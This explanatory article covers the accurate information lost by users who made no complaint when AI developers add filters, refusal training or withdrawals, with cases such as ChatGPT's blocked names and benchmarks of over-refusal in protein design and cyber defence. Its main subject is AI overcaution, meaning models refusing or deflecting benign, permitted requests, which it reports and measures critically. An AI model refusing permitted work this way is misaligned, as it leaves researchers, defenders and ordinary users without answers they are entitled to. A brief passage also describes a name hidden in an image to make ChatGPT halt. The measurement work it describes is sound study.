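# Measuring the accurate information that uninvolved users lose to AI safety mitigations

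## How a fix for one person can cost other people information

When an AI system harms someone, or looks likely to, its developer often changes the system or restricts who can use it. Any such change is a mitigation, whether it corrects one sentence or removes a whole product. The complainant is the person whose reported or expected harm the developer wants to prevent. Third parties are users who neither made the complaint nor caused the harm but are affected by the change. Information loss occurs when some of them no longer get accurate answers they would otherwise have had. A developer can check whether the harm to the complainant has stopped by asking the system the offending question again. Information loss is harder to detect because people rarely report missing an answer they never knew they could have had. Measuring it draws on welfare economics, tests of chatbot refusals and audits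 of content moderation.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) described how the chatbot would begin an answer, delete it and display an error message. 404 Media, a technology news site, got the same result with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a conversation ended the chat, even if the question was about something else, and so did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

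Users on social media soon found more such names. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) adds Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a CNBC anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer. The article traces the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that blocks text the model has produced before it reaches the user. The same names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. The model could therefore still write about these people, and only users of the consumer product lost the answers.

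Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He had worked at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and had exposed the company's bribery of foreign officials. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT wrongly named him as one of the people found guilty. Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice and threatened to sue for defamation. According to Ars Technica, the matter ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days Hood had allowed.

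Hood gave a more complicated account in the Australian newspaper The Courier. He recalled that OpenAI first ignored his letter, then answered aggressively and pointed to a disclaimer on its website. He later dropped the case because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. By then, OpenAI had changed two versions of ChatGPT. The newer one replaced the false story with a correct account of his role in the affair, but the older one returned an error message when anyone asked about his past. Users of the older version therefore also lost the names, dates and places that, Hood said, ChatGPT had been getting right. Ars Technica found that his name still ended chats in late 2024, so the correction either did not last or did not reach everyone.

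The reasons for blocking the other names are mostly guesswork. OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley and a Washington Post article to support it, but he wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that he never sued and that the company never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* noted that Scorza had posted about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, which could explain his block but doesn't prove the cause. Zittrain had made no complaint and did not know why he was on the list, and there were only guesses about Faber. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied under the Techdirt article that the filter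 dated from the Hood affair and existed to prevent false claims about people, and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. That is good evidence of the filter's origin, but OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of why it added each name. ChatGPT could still freely discuss Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, so a lawsuit did not reliably lead to a block.

It is unclear whether the blocks are still in place. The most recent published check appears to date from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and received the old error message each time. A question about Nina Jankowicz, a former US government adviser on disinformation, produced a long answer. The group interpreted the contrast as political censorship. Turley himself did not adopt that interpretation, and it fits poorly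 with a list of blocked names that also includes an Australian whistleblower and an Italian privacy lawyer. The result agrees with earlier reports, but it covers only one blocked name and is more than a year and a half old.

### A false birth date and the public's right to be informed

OpenAI has argued that blocking ChatGPT's answers about a person harms third parties. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. The company replied that it could not correct it, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by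 blocking everything about him. Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (2024) quotes the rest of the reply from noyb's complaint. OpenAI argued that a complete block would violate its own freedom to inform and "the general public's right to be informed", because Schrems is a public figure.

noyb gave this defence no weight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, drew the conclusion that a system which cannot produce accurate results about individuals must not generate data about them at all. On that view a false birth date earns no protection from the public's right to be informed, since a reader who receives it has learned nothing true.

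That answer is sound for the date, but it does not address the accurate statements about Schrems that a complete block would also remove, which were the subject of OpenAI's argument. Taken literally, de Graaf's principle would deprive users of far more information than a block on one name, because no current chatbot is accurate about everyone. OpenAI had weakened its own position by already doing to Hood, an elected official, what it now described as a violation of the public's rights. Neither side's principle ruled out getting ChatGPT to admit that it did not know the birthday, and noyb complained that ChatGPT had failed to do this.

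European regulators have since given companies some reason to apply fixes to a model's output. Christakis describes a July 2024 discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that a language model as such stores no personal data. Under that view, a person's rights to correction and erasure apply to the system's inputs and outputs. Christakis welcomes this as a way to protect people without forcing developers to retrain their models constantly. It also makes an output filter a natural tool for complying with the law, and how much accurate information other users lose depends on how well the filter can separate a false statement from the true ones around it. Christakis wrote in December 2024 that the Austrian complaint was still under examination.

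### From correction to withdrawal

It helps to order developers' mitigations by how much of the system each one affects. Correction is the narrowest, because it replaces the false statement and leaves the rest of the answer alone. Hood got a correction in the newer ChatGPT, as did Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer while correctly giving his home town and the number and gender of his children. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the false claim disappeared after OpenAI updated its model, but that noyb still complained, arguing that the falsehood might remain in the training data. These cases seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement to Schrems that it could not correct a date, but newer model versions may have stopped making these errors without OpenAI being able to correct a chosen fact on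 request.

An output filter inspects finished or half-finished text. The ChatGPT name filter was a crude one that matched strings of letters. A filter can also be a second language model that reads the answer in context. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents with a memory of past sessions disclose private facts, tested a filter of this kind. The filter was given the task, the recipient, the purpose and the kinds of information the agent was allowed to pass on. It suppressed the private disclosures being measured, but it also raised the rate of refusals on tasks that asked for ordinary content. Few deployed filters will have such precise instructions about what is permitted, so these refusals could well be more common in practice.

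Developers can train a model to refuse a kind of request, but the model may then also refuse harmless requests that resemble it. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them or hand them to a less capable model. Because it screens everyone's traffic, even a small error rate can affect many people. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge, but sometimes this also damages related knowledge.

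The broadest mitigation is to withdraw the model. In late 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, one of the company's language models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that someone had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, and it had invented an allegation involving a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation or person existed, that the campaign was in 1998, and that the links Gemma supplied led to error pages or unrelated news. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web interface for developers.

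Google did not address the letter directly. It said that people who were not developers had been using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions, a use it had never intended for the model. Developers kept access through the API. By Google's account, the public lost a source of facts that it should not have been relying on. But Android Authority describes Gemma in AI Studio as a tool for drafting, summarising and generating text, and people who used the web page for that work also lost the model because of a false answer about one senator. Google did not disclose how many people this affected, or how many of them moved to the API or to another model.

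The fixes are ordered, from correction to withdrawal, by how much of the system they change, but a larger change doesn't necessarily lose more information. A string filter is a small piece of code, but one that blocks a common name may withhold a larger number of accurate answers, from more people, than a trained refusal on an obscure topic.

### Who gains and who loses

A mitigation that concerns a named person affects at least four groups. The complainant gains because the false story stops spreading, but may also lose visibility. Turley never asked to be removed from ChatGPT, and he described his choice as appearing falsely as a felon or not appearing at all. This loss of visibility is worth recording, but it differs from information loss, which falls on the user asking about the complainant.

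The second group is people who ask about the complainant. They lose whatever was accurate in the old answer, but they also stop being misled, and a fair count must include that benefit. Hood said that ChatGPT would produce five or six paragraphs about him, some entirely correct, and then add that he had gone to jail. He also said that many people believe its answers without question. Readers who believed the whole answer about him were worse informed on the most important point.

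Suppose 1,000 people ask about a mayor and, without any mitigation, 900 get an accurate answer and 100 get a false story about a conviction. Blocking the mayor's name prevents the 100 false answers but also removes the 900 accurate ones. A perfect correction would prevent the same errors without removing any accurate answers. Nobody reads the false story under either fix, so measuring only the harm to the mayor would not distinguish between them. If 900 of the answers were false and 100 accurate, most of the people asking would be better off with the block than with no fix.

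The third group consists of people who share the complainant's name. Nobody outside OpenAI established which David Mayer the filter concerned, if it concerned any. One candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who had already faced restrictions on his travel and communications because a Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had used "David Mayer" as an alias. The block also affected every other David Mayer who used ChatGPT for a letter or CV containing his name, because a filter that matches only text cannot tell apart people who share a name. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to do so.

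The last group is users with unrelated tasks. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that the block could also be used against users. He hid the name in faint lettering in an image of a mathematics problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, without the user knowing why. Ars Technica noted that a website owner could put a blocked name in a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. *Incident 855* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists ChatGPT's users among those harmed, alongside the six named men.

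In tests, these losses show up as false refusals, also called over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that were safe to answer. They also show up in the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a classifier or filter wrongly flags. Neither is the same as information loss. If ChatGPT refuses to write a birthday poem for someone named David Mayer, that is a false refusal, but the user loses no facts. The user loses nothing accurate if ChatGPT refuses a safe question that it would have answered wrongly. Information can also be lost without a refusal, as when a model leaves a true detail out of an otherwise normal answer or a developer withdraws the product.

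A low false positive rate can also hide a loss that falls on a few people. Suppose 500 of ten million harmless requests contain a blocked name. A filter that stops only those 500 has a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent, even though it blocks every harmless request that contains the name.

### The legal price of a false answer and of silence

Defamation law helps explain why a developer might choose a block that withholds so much information from other users. A false statement about a living person can lead to a defamation claim, though such claims have so far been hard to win. Hood gave up because of the expense. Wilding, in *Test case tanks*, also points to the difficulty of proving that enough people had seen the statement to justify substantial damages. Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, but a Georgia court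 granted summary judgment to OpenAI in May 2025. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the court ruled this way partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact.

The risk grew in July 2026, when Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements by Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the alleged statements included false accusations of sexual assault and arguments in favour of executing him. Adams held that ordinary defamation precedents were enough to decide whether the case could go forward, and left the novel questions about AI for later. The ruling does not establish liability, but Google must go on defending the case, and other developers can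 no longer expect a court to dismiss a similar claim at the first stage.

Blocking a name carries no comparable legal risk, at least in the United States. Turley, a law professor whose own name was blocked, asked whether there might be a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, and found no established American precedent for one. He thought that executives would have little reason to undo such blocks while they faced no liability for them. Europe gives people seeking information somewhat more standing. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) explains that when people ask search engines to remove results about them, European law recognises that the engines' users have a right to receive information. That right can count against an excessive removal. It falls far short of a claim for damages by someone whose chatbot returned an error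 message, and no reported case appears to rest on such a claim.

In the example of the mayor, each of the 100 false answers could become evidence in a lawsuit. Nobody could sue over the loss of the 900 accurate answers that a block removes, and that loss would hurt the developer only by irritating customers. Techdirt took much the same view of the name filter, calling hard-coded blocks perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats and doubting that they could work at scale.

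## Counting refusals of harmless questions

Users rarely complain about lost answers, so researchers use refusal benchmarks to find them. They write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a model is most likely to refuse those by mistake. For example, a question about killing a frozen computer program uses the same verb as a question about killing a person. The researchers send each prompt to a model, often several times because answers vary, and label each reply as an answer, a partial answer or a refusal. The false refusal rate is the share of replies to harmless prompts that are refusals. A model that refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts has a rate of 8 per cent. Some researchers count partial answers as refusals and others report them separately, so published rates may not be comparable.

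*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) traces the method to XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Models refused plainly safe prompts in the set when the wording resembled unsafe content, and a minimal change of wording could turn a refusal into an answer. OR-Bench extended the approach to 80,000 prompts, tested 32 models from eight families, and found that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless prompts more often.

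### The same task with three levels of risk

RefusalBench (unrelated to a benchmark of the same name published in October 2025) applies the method to protein design. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Within a set, only the target protein changes. In one set, the user wants a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the first prompt, a tuberculosis protein in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third.

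Weidener and colleagues sorted the prompts into tiers by fixed rules. The benign tier covers human proteins that carry no biosecurity warning. The borderline tier covers proteins from organisms that require the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. The dual-use tier, named for research that could be used for good or harm, covers toxins and proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms.

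In May 2026 they sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models and collected 13,389 labelled replies. A panel of other language models voted on whether each reply was a full answer, a partial answer, an indirect refusal that deflects or narrows the task, a direct refusal, or a reply without usable content. The rates below combine direct and indirect refusals. The last column comes from a separate set of 15 prompts that openly pursue a harmful goal and that any well-designed model should refuse.

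| Model (company) | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | Youden's J | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 | 100% |
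| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones, so its refusals had little to do with risk. Youden's J, a standard statistic for diagnostic tests, accounts for this by subtracting the share of benign prompts refused from the share of dual-use prompts refused. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues therefore conclude that the raw rate misranks models.

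The raw rate can hide whether a model that refuses more benign prompts also refuses more dangerous ones, as the two Claude versions show. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and every openly harmful prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them, but it refused more than twice as many benign prompts. By majority vote over the five trials, it refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. Researchers working on human proteins therefore lost answers, and the loss depended heavily on the task. The four Anthropic models in the test together refused 10.1 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 per cent of benign requests to design an enzyme.

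J also has a weakness, because it rewards every refusal in the dual-use tier. Those prompts keep a legitimate research setting, and a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so some of the people who would send them are third parties too. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their automated test cannot tell warranted refusals from unwarranted ones above the benign tier, and that experts would have to judge. They also calculated J with the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score then rises from 0.132 to 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970, while the score of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. The second version is fairer for counting losses to third parties because it doesn't reward models for refusing legitimate researchers, but 15 prompts are a small sample for ranking models.

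The refusal rates also reflect how each model was accessed, not just the model itself. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same stated reason, its safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the whole path between user and model, including any filters. In a smaller test, they changed the general instructions that precede each prompt. Refusal rates for three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly when the instructions told the model to refuse if in doubt. A benchmark run through an API can therefore miss what happens in a consumer product. For example, it would have missed ChatGPT's name filter, which never applied to the API.

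### Requests from people defending computers

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was part of an authorised defence, so the paper counted every refusal as a false refusal. Three models from 2024 refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. The rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

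The models refused most often where defenders needed detailed help. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, but none about reading log files. They also refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since requests with such words probably concern more sensitive work.

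Models refused more often when users said they were authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, against 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the first group without the claim of authorisation, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the comparison of vocabulary, because the tasks stayed the same. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 per cent, was for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

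Campbell and colleagues could call every refusal an error because they knew who had sent the requests. The models received only the text, and an attacker could have typed many of the same sentences. The data contain no requests from attackers, so the study cannot show how much misuse the same refusals would have prevented. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can turn to models without safety training, so defenders bear most of the burden. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also defined refusal broadly, using pattern-matching software that counted deflections and vague, generic advice as well as outright refusals, so the 12.2 per cent is not comparable with the rates from RefusalBench.

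### Whether safety tests count third parties

These studies refute the claim that nobody measures what other users lose to mitigations. Weidener and colleagues note that leading developers now compete openly on low false refusal rates. It is more accurate to say that the tests closest to a complaint like Brian Hood's tend to measure only the effects on the complainant.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. Before release, testers checked whether the models would defame private persons. In English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, they tried to make the models confirm a lawsuit that had never taken place and write inaccurate biographies of identifiable real people. In the vast majority of cases, the models refused to write about the person. The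 remaining replies carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to anyone real. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. The team saw room for improvement but no reason to hold back the release.

This test treats a refusal as a good result. The report gives no count of the correct statements that the models withheld, and a model that refused every question would have passed. Refusing questions about private individuals is easy to defend, since a model can provide little information about them that is both accurate and proper to repeat. But the test cannot show whether models also refuse questions about a mayor or a senator, which the public has good reason to ask.

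Elsewhere in the report, Xu and colleagues do measure unnecessary refusals, using the hard part of OR-Bench after each stage of training. The smaller model refused 3.6 per cent of the prompts after the first stage and 81.5 per cent after the last, and the larger one went from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Most of the rise came when the developers trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. Xu and colleagues warn that some OR-Bench prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful. Some of the additional refusals may therefore be correct, but a rise this steep on the same prompts is hard to explain by correct refusals alone.

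The report also includes a test of short factual questions that records correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The smaller model refused more often than its predecessor (13.3 per cent, up from 9.4) and answered correctly less often (15.2 per cent, down from 18.8), while its share of wrong answers hardly changed. The new refusals seem to have replaced correct answers, but this is uncertain because the larger model also gave fewer correct answers than its predecessor while refusing slightly less. Even so, recording the same three outcomes for questions about named people would supply much of what the defamation test leaves out.

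A test that contains only harmful prompts has the same blind spot as the defamation test. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that refuses everything scores as well on such a test as one that recognises harm. The study gave four small open models 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Tülu 3 refused 95 of the harmful prompts and Llama 3.1 refused 92, so Tülu would score higher on the harmful prompts alone. But Tülu also refused 16 of the harmless prompts and Llama only 10, which puts Llama three points ahead when the harmless refusal rate is subtracted from the harmful one. That gap could be chance, and Kimi's results on RefusalBench are a much clearer case.

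### What a balanced score assumes

Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, put both sides into one number. Their subject is a method for merging several language models into one, and their main safety score uses only harmful prompts. In an appendix they add harmless prompts and calculate

balanced score = (*H* + 100 − *B*) / 2,

where *H* is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and *B* the percentage of harmless prompts refused. A perfect model scores 100. A model that refuses everything scores 50, and so does a model that refuses nothing.

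They applied the formula to 749 harmful and 940 harmless prompts. A merged model made with their method refused 75.6 per cent of the harmful prompts and 16.3 per cent of the harmless ones, for a score of 79.6. Models from a rival method refused 52.6 and 3.3 per cent on average and scored 74.6. The more restrictive model still leads on the balanced score, but by 5 points instead of the 23 it leads by when only harmful prompts count. Switching to the balanced score changed the overall ranking, which also covers skills such as mathematics and coding. The rival method rose from third to first, and the new method fell from first to second.

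The formula is Youden's J on a different scale, equal to 50J + 50. Both measures give refusing one percentage point of harmful prompts the same weight as answering one percentage point of harmless prompts. In RefusalBench, the ranking of Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 depends on this weighting, if the dual-use tier stands in for harmful prompts. Grok scores (81.7 + 100 − 3.0) / 2 = 89.35, and Claude scores (100 + 100 − 33.3) / 2 = 83.35. Claude refuses 18.3 percentage points more of the dual-use prompts than Grok, but also 30.3 points more of the benign ones. Claude would score higher if refusing a point of dual-use prompts counted for more than about 1.7 times as much as answering a point of benign ones, for example if it counted twice as much.

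Giving the two percentages equal weight also does not give people equal weight. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. One percentage point of the harmful requests is 10 requests, and one percentage point of the harmless ones is 9,990. A developer who follows the balanced score would therefore accept up to 999 more refusals of harmless requests to stop one more harmful answer. If half of all requests were harmful, the limit would be one. Assuming each refused harmless request would have received a correct answer, the score implicitly treats losing that many correct answers as equal in importance to avoiding one harmful output. This ratio changes with the mix of traffic, whether or not anyone intends it to. A ratio of 999 to one might be reasonable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but hardly for preventing a rude joke.

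### Several safeguards at once

Developers often combine safeguards, and testing each one separately can understate what users lose. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model. They counted every unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whichever component was responsible, because the distinction does not matter to the user. Adding all seven safeguards raised false refusals from 8 to 83 on a set of 100 harmless prompts, and from 16 per cent to more than 99 per cent on a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts.

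When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the 100 prompts were refused by at least one. The full system refused those 60 and 23 others, so adding up the individual results would have undercounted the refusals. They attribute the additional refusals to the combined effect of safeguards that do more than block prompts. One adds an instruction that encourages refusals, and another sends the model several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

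The study also shows that a safeguard with a low error rate on ordinary text can still cause many refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One safeguard, which reads the model's internal activity, had been set to block 1 per cent of a set of everyday instructions. On the 100 harmless prompts, which shared their themes with harmful ones, it raised the refusal rate from 8 to 26 per cent. The figures would surely differ for a current commercial system, but the study gives good reason to test the complete system with prompts close to the subject the safeguards are meant to cover.

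### Limits of the method

Most benchmark prompts were invented, and chosen because models are likely to wrongly refuse them. A false refusal rate of 30 per cent on such prompts therefore does not mean that a model refuses 30 per cent of ordinary questions. The requests from the cyber defence competition are real, but they come from students defending systems against attack in a contest.

The benchmarks also contain few questions about named people. RefusalBench covers proteins and the competition covers computer security, so a developer could block a hundred names without changing either result. A test of the fix for Brian Hood would need to put questions about him with known answers, and questions about other people with the same name, to the product that the public uses.

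Automated judges sometimes mislabel a large share of replies. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge designed to detect successful attacks on a model, but it flagged 61 to 70 per cent of the replies to plain harmless prompts, where there had been no attack, so they used a different judge to label refusals. In the smaller RefusalBench test of changed instructions, one of the three judges reported no usable content in 58.1 per cent of the replies it assessed, but when Weidener and colleagues checked those replies, they found long technical answers.

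The panel in their main test seems to have been more reliable. It agreed with a simple search for refusal phrases on 97.3 per cent of 150 sampled replies, though agreement between two automated methods is weaker evidence than a check by people. The definition of a refusal can affect the measured rate as much as errors do. The main results give DeepSeek R1 a refusal rate of 0.4 per cent on benign prompts, while a supplementary note gives 11.9 per cent, apparently because the higher figure includes replies without usable content.

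A count of refusals misses replies that comply but leave out information. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17 per cent of the dual-use prompts but fully answered only 16.2 per cent. Most of its other replies were partial. The count also gives every refusal the same weight, whether the user loses a minute rephrasing the question or never gets the answer.

Finally, a benchmark does not measure how often real users ask its questions. Opus 4.7's refusals of harmless protein questions matter a great deal to a laboratory that has built its work around the model, but they may affect only a few thousand people. A model that refused 1 per cent of questions about common medicines would score far better on a benchmark but could leave many more people without an answer.

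## Comparing answers before and after a mitigation

To measure how much accurate information users lose, an evaluator has to ask the model the same questions with and without the mitigation and check both sets of answers against reliable sources. Counting refusals is not enough, because the model would have answered some of the refused questions wrongly.

The evaluator also has to compare the replies question by question, because totals can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after a mitigation. It may have answered the same 80 each time, or it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. In the second case, the gains don't help the people whose questions the model now gets wrong.

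A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so answers may change even without a mitigation. It helps to ask each question several times and to compare the old version's answers with each other. If 4 per cent of them switch between correct and wrong, a similar rate after a mitigation is no evidence of an effect. The evaluator should also run the comparison in the product that people use, because a filter such as ChatGPT's name block may not apply to the API.

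### A table of changes

Each reply can be correct, wrong, vague or partial, or missing. Comparing the two versions therefore gives sixteen possible outcomes for the person asking.

| Reply without the mitigation | Correct with it | Wrong with it | Vague or partial with it | No answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No change | Loss, and the user is misled | Loss of some details | Loss of the whole answer |
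| Wrong | Gain from a correction | Still misled | Usually a gain | Gain, because the user is no longer misled |
| Vague or partial | Gain | Loss, and the user is misled | Depends on the details | Loss of any accurate details |
| No answer | Gain | The user is newly misled | Small gain | No change |

The last column matters most for blocks and refusals. Some new refusals replace wrong answers, so an evaluator who counts every new refusal as a loss will overstate how much accurate information users lose.

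In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used an early table of this kind that sorted answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know". They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to admit ignorance more often, and scored the good and bad effects separately. Among questions the model did not answer correctly before or after training, their prudence score is the share on which it admitted ignorance after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct answers that became "I don't know".

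On a set of trivia questions, the training method that produced the most caution raised prudence from 0 to 67.7 per cent, with over-conservativeness of 15.9 per cent. The original model had answered 73.7 per cent of the questions correctly, so about 12 in every 100 questions went from a correct answer to "I don't know", while at most 18 went from a wrong answer to "I don't know". Overall accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. The model may have gained some correct answers on other questions, and some of the 12 may not have been real losses, because Yang and colleagues count replies that express doubt but contain the right answer as accurate. The model is long out of date, but the results show how a small fall in accuracy can hide a larger number of lost answers.

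Scoring only the answers a model still gives can make a loss of information look like an improvement. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, compared 26 models' answers to survey questions about values with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. One open model, OLMo-3 32B, refused 9 per cent of the sensitive questions after the first of three training stages, 19 per cent after the second and 36 per cent after the third. Over the same stages, the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average.

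The models might have got the refused questions wrong anyway. To check, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer when they refused. Across the models, these implied answers were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers the models gave (0.718 against 0.690). That suggests the refusals withheld some accurate information, although the difference in averages did not hold when the researchers widened the set from 29 sensitive questions to 222. An evaluator who still has the earlier version of a model can check this more directly by grading its answers to the questions the later version refuses.

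### Partial answers

Partial answers can differ widely in what they leave out. A model might answer a question about a mayor's career with ten accurate details before a mitigation and six afterwards. A grader who marks both replies correct because neither contains an error would miss the four lost details. A better method is to list the factual statements in each reply, check each one against a source, and record which accurate ones disappeared.

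Listing the statements in each reply also helps when a reply mixes truth and error, as ChatGPT's answers about Brian Hood did. An evaluator should grade such a reply as wrong because it falsely claims he went to jail, but the list would also record the accurate details that a block removes.

Counting details also has a weakness, because some details are more useful than others. Omitting a warning about a dangerous combination of medicines counts the same as omitting the year a company changed its logo. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which details an adequate answer needs.

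### An example with 10,000 questions

Suppose users ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about one person. It answers 8,000 correctly and 500 wrongly, and does not answer the other 1,500. After a complaint, the developer adds a filter that blocks the person's name, and the chatbot then answers none of the 10,000 questions.

| Reply before the filter | Number of questions | Reply after the filter | Effect on the people asking |
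|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,000 | None | They lose accurate information |
| Wrong | 500 | None | They are no longer misled |
| None | 1,500 | None | No change |

A test for the problem in the complaint would show complete success, because false answers fall from 500 to 0. A count of refusals would rise by 8,500, which combines lost correct answers with prevented errors. The paired comparison separates the two, showing that 8,000 correct answers were lost and 500 people avoided being misled. Whether the filter was worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than a missing one.

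The 8,000 lost answers may contain far fewer than 8,000 facts. If 6,000 people asked what office the person holds, the filter withheld the same fact 6,000 times. A test set with one question per fact would give this loss the same weight as the loss of a detail that only one user wanted. To estimate the loss to users, the evaluator needs to either know how often people ask each question or draw the questions at random from real conversations.

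### What users can find elsewhere

The 8,000 lost answers are a gross loss, because some users will find the information elsewhere. If 6,000 users find it with a search engine, they lose time but no information, and the net loss is 2,000 answers.

Substitute sources can also change how much the filter helps. Some of the 500 people who would have received a false answer may now search elsewhere and find the true one, which leaves them better off than having no answer. Others would have checked the chatbot's answer anyway and discovered the mistake, so the filter helped them less than the table suggests. A complete comparison would record what people believe at the end of their search, with and without the mitigation. The developer's logs don't include this because they end when the user leaves the chatbot.

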